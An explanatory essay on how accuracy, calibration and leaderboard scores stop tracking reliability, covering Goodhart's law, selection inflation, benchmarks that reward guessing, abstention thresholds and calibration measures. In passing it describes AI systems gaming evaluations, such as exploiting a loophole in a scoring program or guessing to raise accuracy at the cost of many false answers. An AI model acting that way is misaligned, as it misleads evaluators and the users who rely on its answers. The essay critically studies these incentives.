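# When AI accuracy and calibration scores stop tracking reliability

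## What accuracy and calibration measure, and how they come apart from reliability

Accuracy and calibration are two ways to score a system that answers questions or makes predictions. Accuracy is the share of cases the system gets right. Calibration is how closely the probabilities it gives match how often the events happen. If a weather forecast is well calibrated, it rains on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. Companies publish scores like these when they release a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots), and hospitals look at them before using a prediction model to flag patients for extra care.

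The company's customers and the hospital's doctors want to know whether they can depend on the system. Reliability is how dependably a system does its task under the conditions in which people use it, including how it fails. Nobody can observe that in advance, so people compute a metric, a number that comes from the system's outputs, and use it as a proxy for the target property, the one they care about. This is reasonable as long as the two move together, and much of the time they do. But a metric can hold steady, or even rise, after it has stopped tracking the target property.

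### The basic measures

A hypothetical hospital model estimates the risk that a patient will get worse within a day. It gives 50 patients a risk of 90%, and 30 of them get worse. It gives another 50 patients a risk of 10%, and 10 of them get worse. If staff read any risk above 50% as a prediction that the patient will get worse, the model is right about 30 patients in the first group and 40 in the second, so its accuracy is 70%.

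Discrimination is the ability to rank patients by risk, usually measured by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient who got worse had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. Here 40 patients got worse and 60 did not, which makes 2,400 pairs. The model ranks 1,200 pairs correctly, ties on 1,000 and ranks 200 incorrectly, so the AUROC is (1,200 + 500) / 2,400, or about 0.71. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

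Neither number depends on whether "90%" means 90%. For that one needs a measure of calibration. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |average predicted risk in group g − observed frequency in group g|

where n_g is the size of the group and N the total. The gaps in the example are 30 points and 10 points, and the groups are equal in size, so the ECE is 0.20. Another measure, the calibration slope, comes from a regression of the outcomes on the predicted log-odds:

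log-odds of the event = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

The slope is b. It is 1 when the spread of the predicted risks is right, below 1 when the predictions are too extreme and above 1 when they are too timid. The example gives 0.41, which is very extreme. Finally, the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

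Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better, and the model scores 0.25. That is exactly what it would get by giving everybody a risk of 50%.

Now suppose someone corrects the model's output to 60% for the first group and 20% for the second, the actual rates in those groups.

| Measure | Risks of 90% and 10% | Risks of 60% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0 |
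| Calibration slope | 0.41 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The correction leaves accuracy and AUROC unchanged, but it could matter a great deal to a patient. If doctors want to give extra care to anyone with a predicted risk above 15%, the whole low-risk group, ten of whom get worse, would miss out under the first version but receive it under the second. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, make the same point with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all of its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though no woman would then seem to need advanced surgery.

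The Brier score detects this problem because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Accuracy lacks that property at most of the thresholds doctors would use, and on question-answering tests it also gives a guess some chance of credit but an honest "I don't know" none. A model can reach an ECE of zero by giving every patient the same average risk. The Brier score can also mislead, because its range depends on how common the outcome is (*A Personalized Predictive Model that Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration*, 2024). If 1% of patients get worse, a model that gives everyone a risk of 1% scores about 0.01, which looks excellent even though its predictions don't help a doctor identify who needs help.

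A model can do well on every measure in the table and still not be worth using. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 when researchers tested it on 894 new patients. Whether it helps depends on how harmful false positives are compared with false negatives. Doctors who operate at a 10% risk of cancer accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, and none of these measures accounts for that tradeoff. Van Calster and colleagues therefore consider it a mistake to conclude from good discrimination and calibration alone that a model can guide surgery.

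### Whether a test measures what it claims to

It is clear what the hospital model predicts. Language models are harder to evaluate because a test may be meant to measure something like "reasoning" or "safety". *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls such quantities constructs, a social science term for things that can't be measured directly the way a person's height can. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is meant to measure.

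Comparing scores across tests can help show whether a test measures what its name claims. Several tests of mathematical reasoning should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and their scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). If maths scores correlate just as strongly with general knowledge scores as with other maths scores, the name on the test is misleading.

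For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks (standard test sets with a scoring method) from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so roughly four benchmarks in ten had a definition that was both stated and widely agreed. Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement, and where two reviewers read the same paper they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The sample also leaves out tests that companies release without going through a conference. I would not rely on the exact percentages, but the overall picture is consistent with other research. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*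 (2025) gathers about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject is the limits of current benchmarking.

The review gives an example of how a test that looks valid can mislead, even when nobody cheats. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score on a benchmark made from these questions is therefore weak evidence about problems with large, awkward numbers, which language models have struggled with.

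### Goodhart's law

Rewarding people for a score can widen such a gap. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it to control something. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about audit in British universities that credits the idea to Keith Hoskin. Strathern observed that the more an upper second-class degree becomes the expected result, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

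Goodhart's law works as a proverb but is too coarse to be an explanation, because a measure can fail under pressure in quite different ways. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse, and describes four mechanisms.

The simplest form is selection on a noisy measure, called regressional Goodhart. The metric equals the goal plus some random error, so choosing the highest scores selects for large errors as well as real merit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest person available is probably not the best player. Only an exact metric avoids this problem, but one can correct for it by expecting less of the winner than the score suggests.

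In the extremal mechanism, people learn how a metric relates to a goal from ordinary cases, and optimisation then pushes beyond them. A wind gauge may track storm damage well until the wind exceeds the highest speed it can register. Beyond that point the readings are too low and the old relationship no longer holds. The relationship itself may change at the extreme, or it may always have been curved, with the early data covering too narrow a range to show it. Either way, the change can come with little warning, which makes it harder to plan for than plain noise.

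Causal failures come from acting on the system. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, and puts up so many in one place that they slow the wind. The model was correct when the builder consulted it. A teacher who trains pupils in test-taking does something similar, raising their marks on two tests and weakening what each mark reveals about the other. (A hospital alert can do it too, when a doctor acts on a warning and so prevents the outcome that would have proved it right.)

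The fourth mechanism, the adversarial one, requires a second party with its own aims. The usual example is colonial India, where officials supposedly paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. The story may not be true, but it illustrates how people who are rewarded for raising a number look for the easiest way to raise it, which may not involve the goal at all. Deliberate gaming often works through one of the other mechanisms. For instance, someone who knows that a buyer will pick the highest score can add random variation to the scores the buyer chooses from.

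### Picking the best of several versions

The first mechanism sounds harmless, so it is worth putting numbers on. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model and all ten have a true accuracy of 80%, meaning that each would get 80% right on an endless supply of similar questions. The developer tests each version on 500 questions. The scores scatter around 80% with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018

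or about 1.8 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. So the best version will on average score about 80 + 1.54 × 1.8, or 82.8%. The developer reports 82.8%, has told no lie about the test, and has a model that is no better than the other nine. On 500 new questions it would fall back, on average, to 80%.

This result assumes that the versions' errors are independent. If all ten are tested on the same 500 questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, their scores move together and the inflation shrinks. The result also changes if the versions really differ in accuracy. If their true accuracies also have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the winner will on average score about 83.9% and have a true accuracy of about 81.9%, so about half of the apparent gain from picking it is real and the rest is luck.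 Readers could allow for this if test makers published margins of error, but only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends on the difference between their skill levels. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some companies test several variants in private and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they counted 10 private variants from Google, none from academic laboratories and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models.

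To see how much private testing helps, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them on the leaderboard. The researchers then entered two variants of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Chance can produce a 17-point gap between identical copies here, because the margins of error were about 20 points either way. A single pair cannot measure the advantage of picking the best copy, but the margins allow a rough estimate. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points above its true level. That would have been enough to move it past several competitors.

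The 38-point gap between the two different variants is harder to interpret. Some of it is presumably noise, and some may be a real difference in how much visitors liked the answers. Choosing the variant that people prefer is ordinary product development, and it misleads nobody as long as the company releases that same variant and visitors' votes reflect what customers need. Singh and colleagues report that neither condition could be relied on. The site didn't guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one on sale. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data instead of none, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test set that resembles the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. They disclose this, and the private variants and duplicate scores are matters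 of fact, but the affiliation is relevant to the paper's stronger language about preferential treatment.

### When more optimisation does harm

In the ten-version example the reported score is too high but the choice does no damage. Under what conditions would pushing on a metric make things worse? Some recent mathematics gives a partial answer. Write the metric as

M = G + ξ

where G is the goal and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error. To optimise harder is to keep only the cases in which M is above some threshold, and then to raise the threshold. The question is what happens to G among the cases that remain.

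It depends largely on the distribution's tail, meaning how fast the probability of very large values falls. A normal distribution has a light tail, so values many standard deviations from the mean almost never occur. Enormous values are also rare under a power law, but its tail is heavy enough that some should be expected.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, first consider a metric M that is the sum of a goal G and an error ξ, both normally distributed, with the goal varying more than the error. An enormous error is too improbable to explain a very high score alone, so a very high score also needs a high G. If the goal and the error are independent, then as the minimum score rises, the average G among cases above it rises proportionally, at a rate of Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)). The correlation between M and G among those cases shrinks towards zero.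 The metric therefore becomes useless for ranking the very best cases, but selecting for higher scores still improves G. They call this "benign" Goodhart.

When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score nearly always reflects a very large error and depends little on the goal, G. If the error is independent of G and G is light-tailed, G stops improving short of its maximum however strongly one optimizes the score, which is the "weak" form. In the "strong" form, G falls to its minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors tend to occur where G is small, and the expected value of G shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises.

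*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) estimates how selective one can be before choosing candidates by a metric may backfire. It assumes that the metric's error is independent of the goal. When the error has a thick tail, the limit is about the top half of candidates if the metric and goal have a correlation of 0.9, and the top 14% if the correlation is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. When the error is normal, the paper's rough rule would allow selection down to about one candidate in fifty billion at a correlation of 0.99.

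When choosing the top scorer on a test of AI systems, it matters a lot where the error in the scores comes from. Error from the random selection of 500 questions is roughly normally distributed, so the top score exaggerates the system's skill, but choosing that system rarely does harm. A loophole in the scoring program is more dangerous because a system that finds it can go from a middling score to a perfect one with no gain in skill, and a search for the highest score will find any loophole that exists.

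The theorems cover only particular families of distributions, and most describe what happens as the metric grows without limit, whereas accuracy stops at 100%. The outcome also depends on more than the tail. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case, a lighter tail on the error makes the goal fall faster because of how they tie the error to the goal. The largest difficulty is practical, since people would have to measure the goal to know the tail of the error, and they use a metric because they cannot. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude from this that the harmful form is the plausible default for general-purpose AI and that developers should accept a limit on optimisation. Their main reason is that such a system's error can grow along the many dimensions its training objective leaves open. That seems a fair reason to worry, but it is an argument from plausibility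 that does not follow from the theorems, and not knowing the shape of a tail is no evidence that it is heavy.

### Drift, which needs no optimiser

All of these failures begin when someone optimizes a metric or acts on it, but a metric can also lose its meaning without either. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* describes how the logistic EuroSCORE, a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery, soon became out of date because surgical results improved quickly and patients did better than its underlying data implied. This is drift, a change over time in inputs, outcomes or working practices that alters how a fixed model performs. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, found it in four hospital models that nobody had modified.

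Drift is not a Goodhart effect by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, which requires optimisation to cause the collapse. People call both failures "Goodhart-style" because they look the same from the outside. In both, a number that used to be a good guide no longer is, and often the number itself shows no sign of the change. The term was already used loosely. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online reply to an early version of the four mechanisms, objects that selection on noise does not feel like what the original law was about, and that any natural definition wide enough to include it becomes very broad.

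The loose usage matters mainly when someone has to fix the problem, because drift and inflated scores need different remedies. A hospital whose model has drifted needs recent data and a recalibrated or updated model. Secret test questions or looking for cheating would not help. A leaderboard with inflated scores needs fresh questions and a limit on each company's private attempts, since recalibrating the models would not change the incentive to inflate scores. Re-testing on new cases of the same kind as the old ones can often distinguish the two problems. It will lower a score inflated by selection or gaming, but it will not reveal drift, which shows up only in current cases.

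## Accuracy scores that reward guessing

A scoring rule can reward guessing even when the test questions are new. Most tests that put questions to a language model give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while declining to answer earns none, so guessing scores better on average whenever the model has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that some guess always has a higher expected score than declining to answer, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They assume only that the list of plausible answers is finite and that the grader accepts at least one of them, which means at least one answer must have a probability above zero of being right.

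Suppose two models can each correctly answer 50 of the 100 questions on a test without guessing. The first model abstains on the rest. The second guesses on all of them, getting 5 right and 45 wrong. A grader can score both models by accuracy alone or subtract a penalty for each error.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
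| Guessing model | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55 | 10 | −80 |

The guessing model has the higher accuracy score, but only because some of its guesses are lucky. Anyone who relies on that model gets 45 false answers mixed in with 55 true ones. A penalty of more than a ninth of a point per wrong answer would put the cautious model ahead, because the guesses gain 5 points and lose 45 times the penalty.

SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, shows the same pattern in two real models from OpenAI.

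| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini's accuracy was 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When GPT-5-mini did answer, it was right 43% of the time, against 21% for o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues then repeated the test with an instruction never to abstain and to make a best guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, and o4-mini's was 20.2%, so o4-mini's original lead came entirely from guessing more often. If the original test had subtracted one point for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would have scored −4.8 and o4-mini −56.2, both lower than a program that always answered "I don't know".

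### How the popular tests grade

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests from four public leaderboards in mid-2025 to see how common right-or-wrong grading is. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". These included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and SWE-bench, where models try to fix problems in real software and a wrong fix scores the same as an admission of uncertainty. In the tenth, WildBench, language models grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" would plausibly earn a 3 or 4 because it does not help the user, while a fair reply with some factual errors would earn a 5 or 6.

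Ten is a small sample, and the larger collections behind these leaderboards contain tests where admitting ignorance is correct. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim who both run from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell. But companies quote results from several of the ten when they release a model, so the ten are a sensible choice for an argument about incentives.

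Scoring is half of the paper's explanation for hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models state with apparent confidence. The other half is pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that would let a model work them out from other examples. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated pretrained model will make errors about such facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of them that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should give false answers for about 20% of birthdays or more. Later training can reduce these errors, and a model can always avoid them by abstaining.

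The paper claims that accuracy scores hold back this later work because developers use them to choose data, algorithms and finished models. It demonstrates the incentive to guess but doesn't measure how much hallucination that incentive causes. OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini is some evidence that developers can resist it, since the model abstains often and has lower SimpleQA accuracy as a result. Three of the four researchers have worked at OpenAI, so they are well placed to know how a developer uses scores, but a developer also benefits from attributing part of the fault to other people's tests.

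### Putting a price on errors

If a wrong answer costs L points, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining scores zero, so answering pays only when p is above the threshold

t = L / (1 + L)

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points for wrong answers give confidence thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, as in accuracy scoring. A tester can set the same thresholds without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention. For example, a student who gets 0.75 points for leaving a question blank should answer only when more than 75% sure.

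Examiners have long penalized people for wrong answers, but the right penalty depends on how the answers will be used. Expanding an acronym incorrectly rarely does much harm, whereas overstating how many people a lift can carry might. If a test doesn't state its penalty, the model has to guess how cautious to be, and a model tuned to one penalty will appear to answer too often or too rarely under another.

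Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubric" questions, which state the scoring rule in the prompt (the text the model receives). When unsure, a good model would guess if the prompt sets no penalty for errors and decline to answer if the penalty is high. The researchers want test makers to add such rules to well-known tests instead of building more hallucination tests, which rarely appear on leaderboards.

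In February 2026 they tested the idea on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They wanted to see which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard, in which a model answers each question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows the average score per question without the safeguard, then with it.

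| Model | Accuracy, no rule in the prompt | Penalty of 1, no rule in the prompt | Penalty of 1, rule in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When each error lost a point, the safeguard raised every score, whether or not the prompt mentioned the penalty. The penalty alone is therefore enough to make the safeguard attractive. Without the safeguard, scores rose by between 0.03 and 0.20 when the prompt stated the penalty, as the models became somewhat more cautious about answering.

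The paper also reports that the safeguard improves plain accuracy when the prompt states that there is no penalty. Abstaining is pointless under that rule, so the researchers used a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers. Accuracy rose by 0.01 to 0.02. This shows that a second attempt helps a little, but it does not show whether a developer would accept more abstention.

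Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at the higher penalties of 3 and 9, so abstaining on every question would have scored better. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, even though it was instructed to abstain if its chance of being right was below 75%. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough.

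Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence, and it may be. A model that overestimates its chance of being right will answer too often, but so will a model that has a reasonable estimate and fails to compare it with the threshold. The scores look the same in both cases, but more accurate estimates will not help in the second.

### Whether models apply the threshold

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tries to separate these explanations in much smaller models. The main experiments use 12 checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different stages of training. They come from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Moon gave them 500 trivia questions with the scoring rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording, and then repeated the questions with one more line, which told the model to reply with only its answer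 or with "I abstain". These are the average abstention rates:

| | No scoring rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. The 91% alone could mislead a tester into thinking the models had become suitably cautious. A stricter threshold should never make a model answer more, but raising it from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

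Abstention may have stayed flat partly because a model that already abstains on 93% of questions has little room to abstain more. Moon checked this with more open models. Four of them abstained on between 38% and 66% of questions with the extra line, and the stricter threshold raised that by at most 3.4 percentage points. Without the extra line, decisions on individual questions were also often inconsistent. A model that applies the rule to a fixed estimate can't decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one, but the checkpoints did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did it on 40%. Moon acknowledges that stating a threshold might itself shift a model's estimate, and that noise could explain some of the reversals.

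In another experiment, Moon supplied the probability that an answer was correct instead of having the model estimate it. Each checkpoint was shown its own earlier answer and this probability, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.04. OLMo 3 gave a lot of weight to the stated probability, so the low score suggests that it failed to apply the threshold. The result is harder to interpret for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, because their own estimates influenced their decisions about as much as the stated probability did.

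A separate program can apply the threshold when the model does not. Moon asked each checkpoint whether its own answer was correct, converted the reply into a calibrated probability using questions with known answers, and withheld every answer that fell below the threshold. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The procedure clearly outscored the "I abstain" line only at 50%. Its score also depended on the questions used for calibration. When Moon calibrated it on one trivia set and applied it to another, at the 75% threshold it scored below a model that always abstains. Swapping the two sets did not cause this problem.

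Training did not reliably control when the model answered either. Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer or abstain according to thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at others. At 75%, the model answered 1% of questions, but it answered more than 90% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question. A single run on a different model went better, so these results don't prove that training can't work.

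These results probably apply only partly to frontier models. In the closest comparison, Moon tested the finished versions of the four small models on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, both these models and Kalai and colleagues' four frontier models scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. Unlike the frontier models, none of the small models abstained detectably more at 90% than at 75%. Size seems to help, since in three model families the larger version responded more to the threshold when Moon supplied the probability, though this improvement didn't always carry over to decisions about the model's own answers. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on the test with supplied probabilities, but its abstention with the extra line still rose by only 3.4 points.

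Moon reviews earlier studies of larger models, which had mixed results. Kumaran and colleagues found that large models abstained more as the instructed threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%. RiskEval found that models abstained at nearly the same rate across different stated penalties. All of this evidence predates the newest models.

So there is no good reason to expect a change as small as −0.8 points from a frontier model, and Kalai and colleagues' own data suggest otherwise. Moon's warning about method applies to models of any size. A high abstention rate is evidence that a model follows a threshold only if the tester also moves the threshold and finds that the model's decisions change with it. Kalai and colleagues did move the threshold, but they did not compare its effect with that of a format change like Moon's.

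### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

One widely followed test, AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), already penalises wrong answers. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes rankings. Its designers cite an earlier version of Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' argument, published in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), as a reason for the penalty. The test consists of difficult factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software, and the models have no search tools. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but it does not state a penalty.

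A grading model sorts the replies into right (R), partly right (P), wrong (W) and abstained (A). The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

Index = 100 × (R − W) / (R + P + W + A)

This is the score with a penalty of 1, so it favours answering when the chance of being right is above 50%. It runs from −100 to 100. The test also has a "hallucination rate":

Hallucination rate = W / (P + W + A)

The denominator contains only the questions the model did not answer correctly, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one. In the 100-question example, the cautious model has an index of 50 and a hallucination rate of 0%, and the guessing model has an index of 10 and a rate of 100%.

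The test launched in 2025 with 6,000 questions and 36 models. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus was less accurate, at 36%, but had the best index, 4.8. Only two other models had an index above zero.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports results from around the start of November 2026 on a harder set of 3,000 questions, which leaves out those the company removed because most models could answer them. Gemini 4 Carbon led the index with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Models scored almost the same on the public and private questions, so there is little sign that they had learned the public ones. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. We can use the published figures to work out roughly what each model did with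 100 questions.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | about 59 |
| Wrong | about 22 | about 5 |
| Abstained or partly right | about 10 | about 37 |
| Index | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |

Fable 5.1 gave about nine more correct answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how heavily errors count, and the two tie if each wrong answer loses roughly half a point. Someone who checks every answer anyway might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1, but someone who acts on the answers directly should prefer Carbon.

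Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in the same results, at 4%. Newer models have since taken the top two places on accuracy, with Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026).

About a quarter of the answers Fable 5.1 gave were wrong, so its 69% rate is not the share of its answers that were false. The designers had selected questions that were hard for leading models, and the share of wrong answers would presumably be much lower on everyday questions.

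The rate also has a serious weakness as a score. A model that refuses every question gives no wrong answers, so W is zero and it scores a perfect 0%. MiniCPM5-1B came close to this on the older version of the test. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed it as having the lowest hallucination rate of any model, 1%, which means it gave a wrong answer to only about one in a hundred of the questions it did not answer correctly. Judging by its name, it has about a billion parameters, and nobody would choose a model that small for its knowledge.

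The hallucination rate can get worse even when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Its rate is 10 out of the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it abstained on, and nothing else changes, its rate rises to 10 out of 20, or 50%.

The index is much harder to game, because a model that refuses every question scores zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a zero would have ranked fourth out of 36 at launch, though even the model that refused most often attempted 42% of the questions. The leaders now score around 50, so a model that refused everything would no longer rank near the top.

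But the company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, doesn't use the Omniscience Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on the test counts for 10% of the ranking and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. A model that refused every question would get all 5 points for its hallucination rate and none for accuracy. Refusing everything would still be a poor strategy, because on the estimates above Carbon earns about 10 points from the two parts together and Fable 5.1 about 8.

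However, the split weakens the reward for learning more. If Fable 5.1 learned the answers to questions it now declines, amounting to 1% of the total, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy but lose about 0.11 because its hallucination rate would rise. Publishing every model's shares of right, wrong, partly right and declined answers would avoid this problem, because readers could apply whatever penalty suits their use.

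## Calibration scores that reward uninformative forecasts

A penalty for wrong answers helps most when a model's confidence is accurate, so some testers ask for a probability with each answer and compare those probabilities with the results. They usually measure the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency. But a forecaster can lower its ECE by making its forecasts less informative.

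Suppose two forecasters give probabilities for the same 100 events. The informed one gives 50 events a 90% chance, and 47 of them happen. It gives the other 50 a 10% chance, and 4 of them happen. The second forecaster gives every event a 50% chance.

| | Informed forecaster | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.066 | 0.25 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.93 | 0.50 |

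The informed forecaster's gaps are 4 points in one group and 2 in the other, for an average of 3. The constant forecaster is off by only 1 point, because 51 of the 100 events happened. Anyone choosing between them by ECE would therefore pick the constant forecaster, even though its forecasts don't distinguish between events.

The Brier score ranks the informed forecaster higher because it adds two quantities. The first is the average squared gap between forecast and frequency in each group. The second is the average of f × (1 − f), where f is the frequency in the group. It shrinks as a forecaster gets better at separating events that happen from events that don't. The informed forecaster scores 0.001 + 0.065 = 0.066, and the constant one scores 0.0001 + 0.2499 = 0.25. ECE reflects only the gaps, which are slightly smaller for the constant forecaster, and leaves out the large difference in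 how well the two forecasters separate events.

### Base rates and cancelled errors

The constant forecaster does well because its errors partly cancel. The informed forecaster expected 45 events in its high group and got 47, then expected 5 in its low group and got 4. ECE adds the two misses, giving 3 in 100. In a single group they would partly offset each other, leaving 1 in 100. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that replacing all of a forecaster's forecasts with their average never worsens its ECE or its score on any other calibration measure then known, whatever the outcomes.

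The informed forecaster may have made no mistake. If the true chances were exactly 90% and 10%, luck alone would give it an ECE of about 0.033 on average, against about 0.024 for the constant forecaster. Hartline and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which the true probabilities are spread between 1/3 and 2/3 and no two are the same. If ECE compares each distinct forecast with its own outcomes, a forecaster who reports the true probabilities has each forecast compared with a single 0 or 1, so its ECE is at least 1/3. Someone who says 50% every time gets an ECE close to zero with enough cases, and so does someone who always says 50.1%, although that forecast isn't calibrated.

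A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast has another way to improve its score. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which events come in blocks of three: a coin toss, something that certainly won't happen, and something that certainly will. An honest forecaster says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 blocks, the tosses will rarely split evenly, so the honest forecaster's ECE averages about 0.013.

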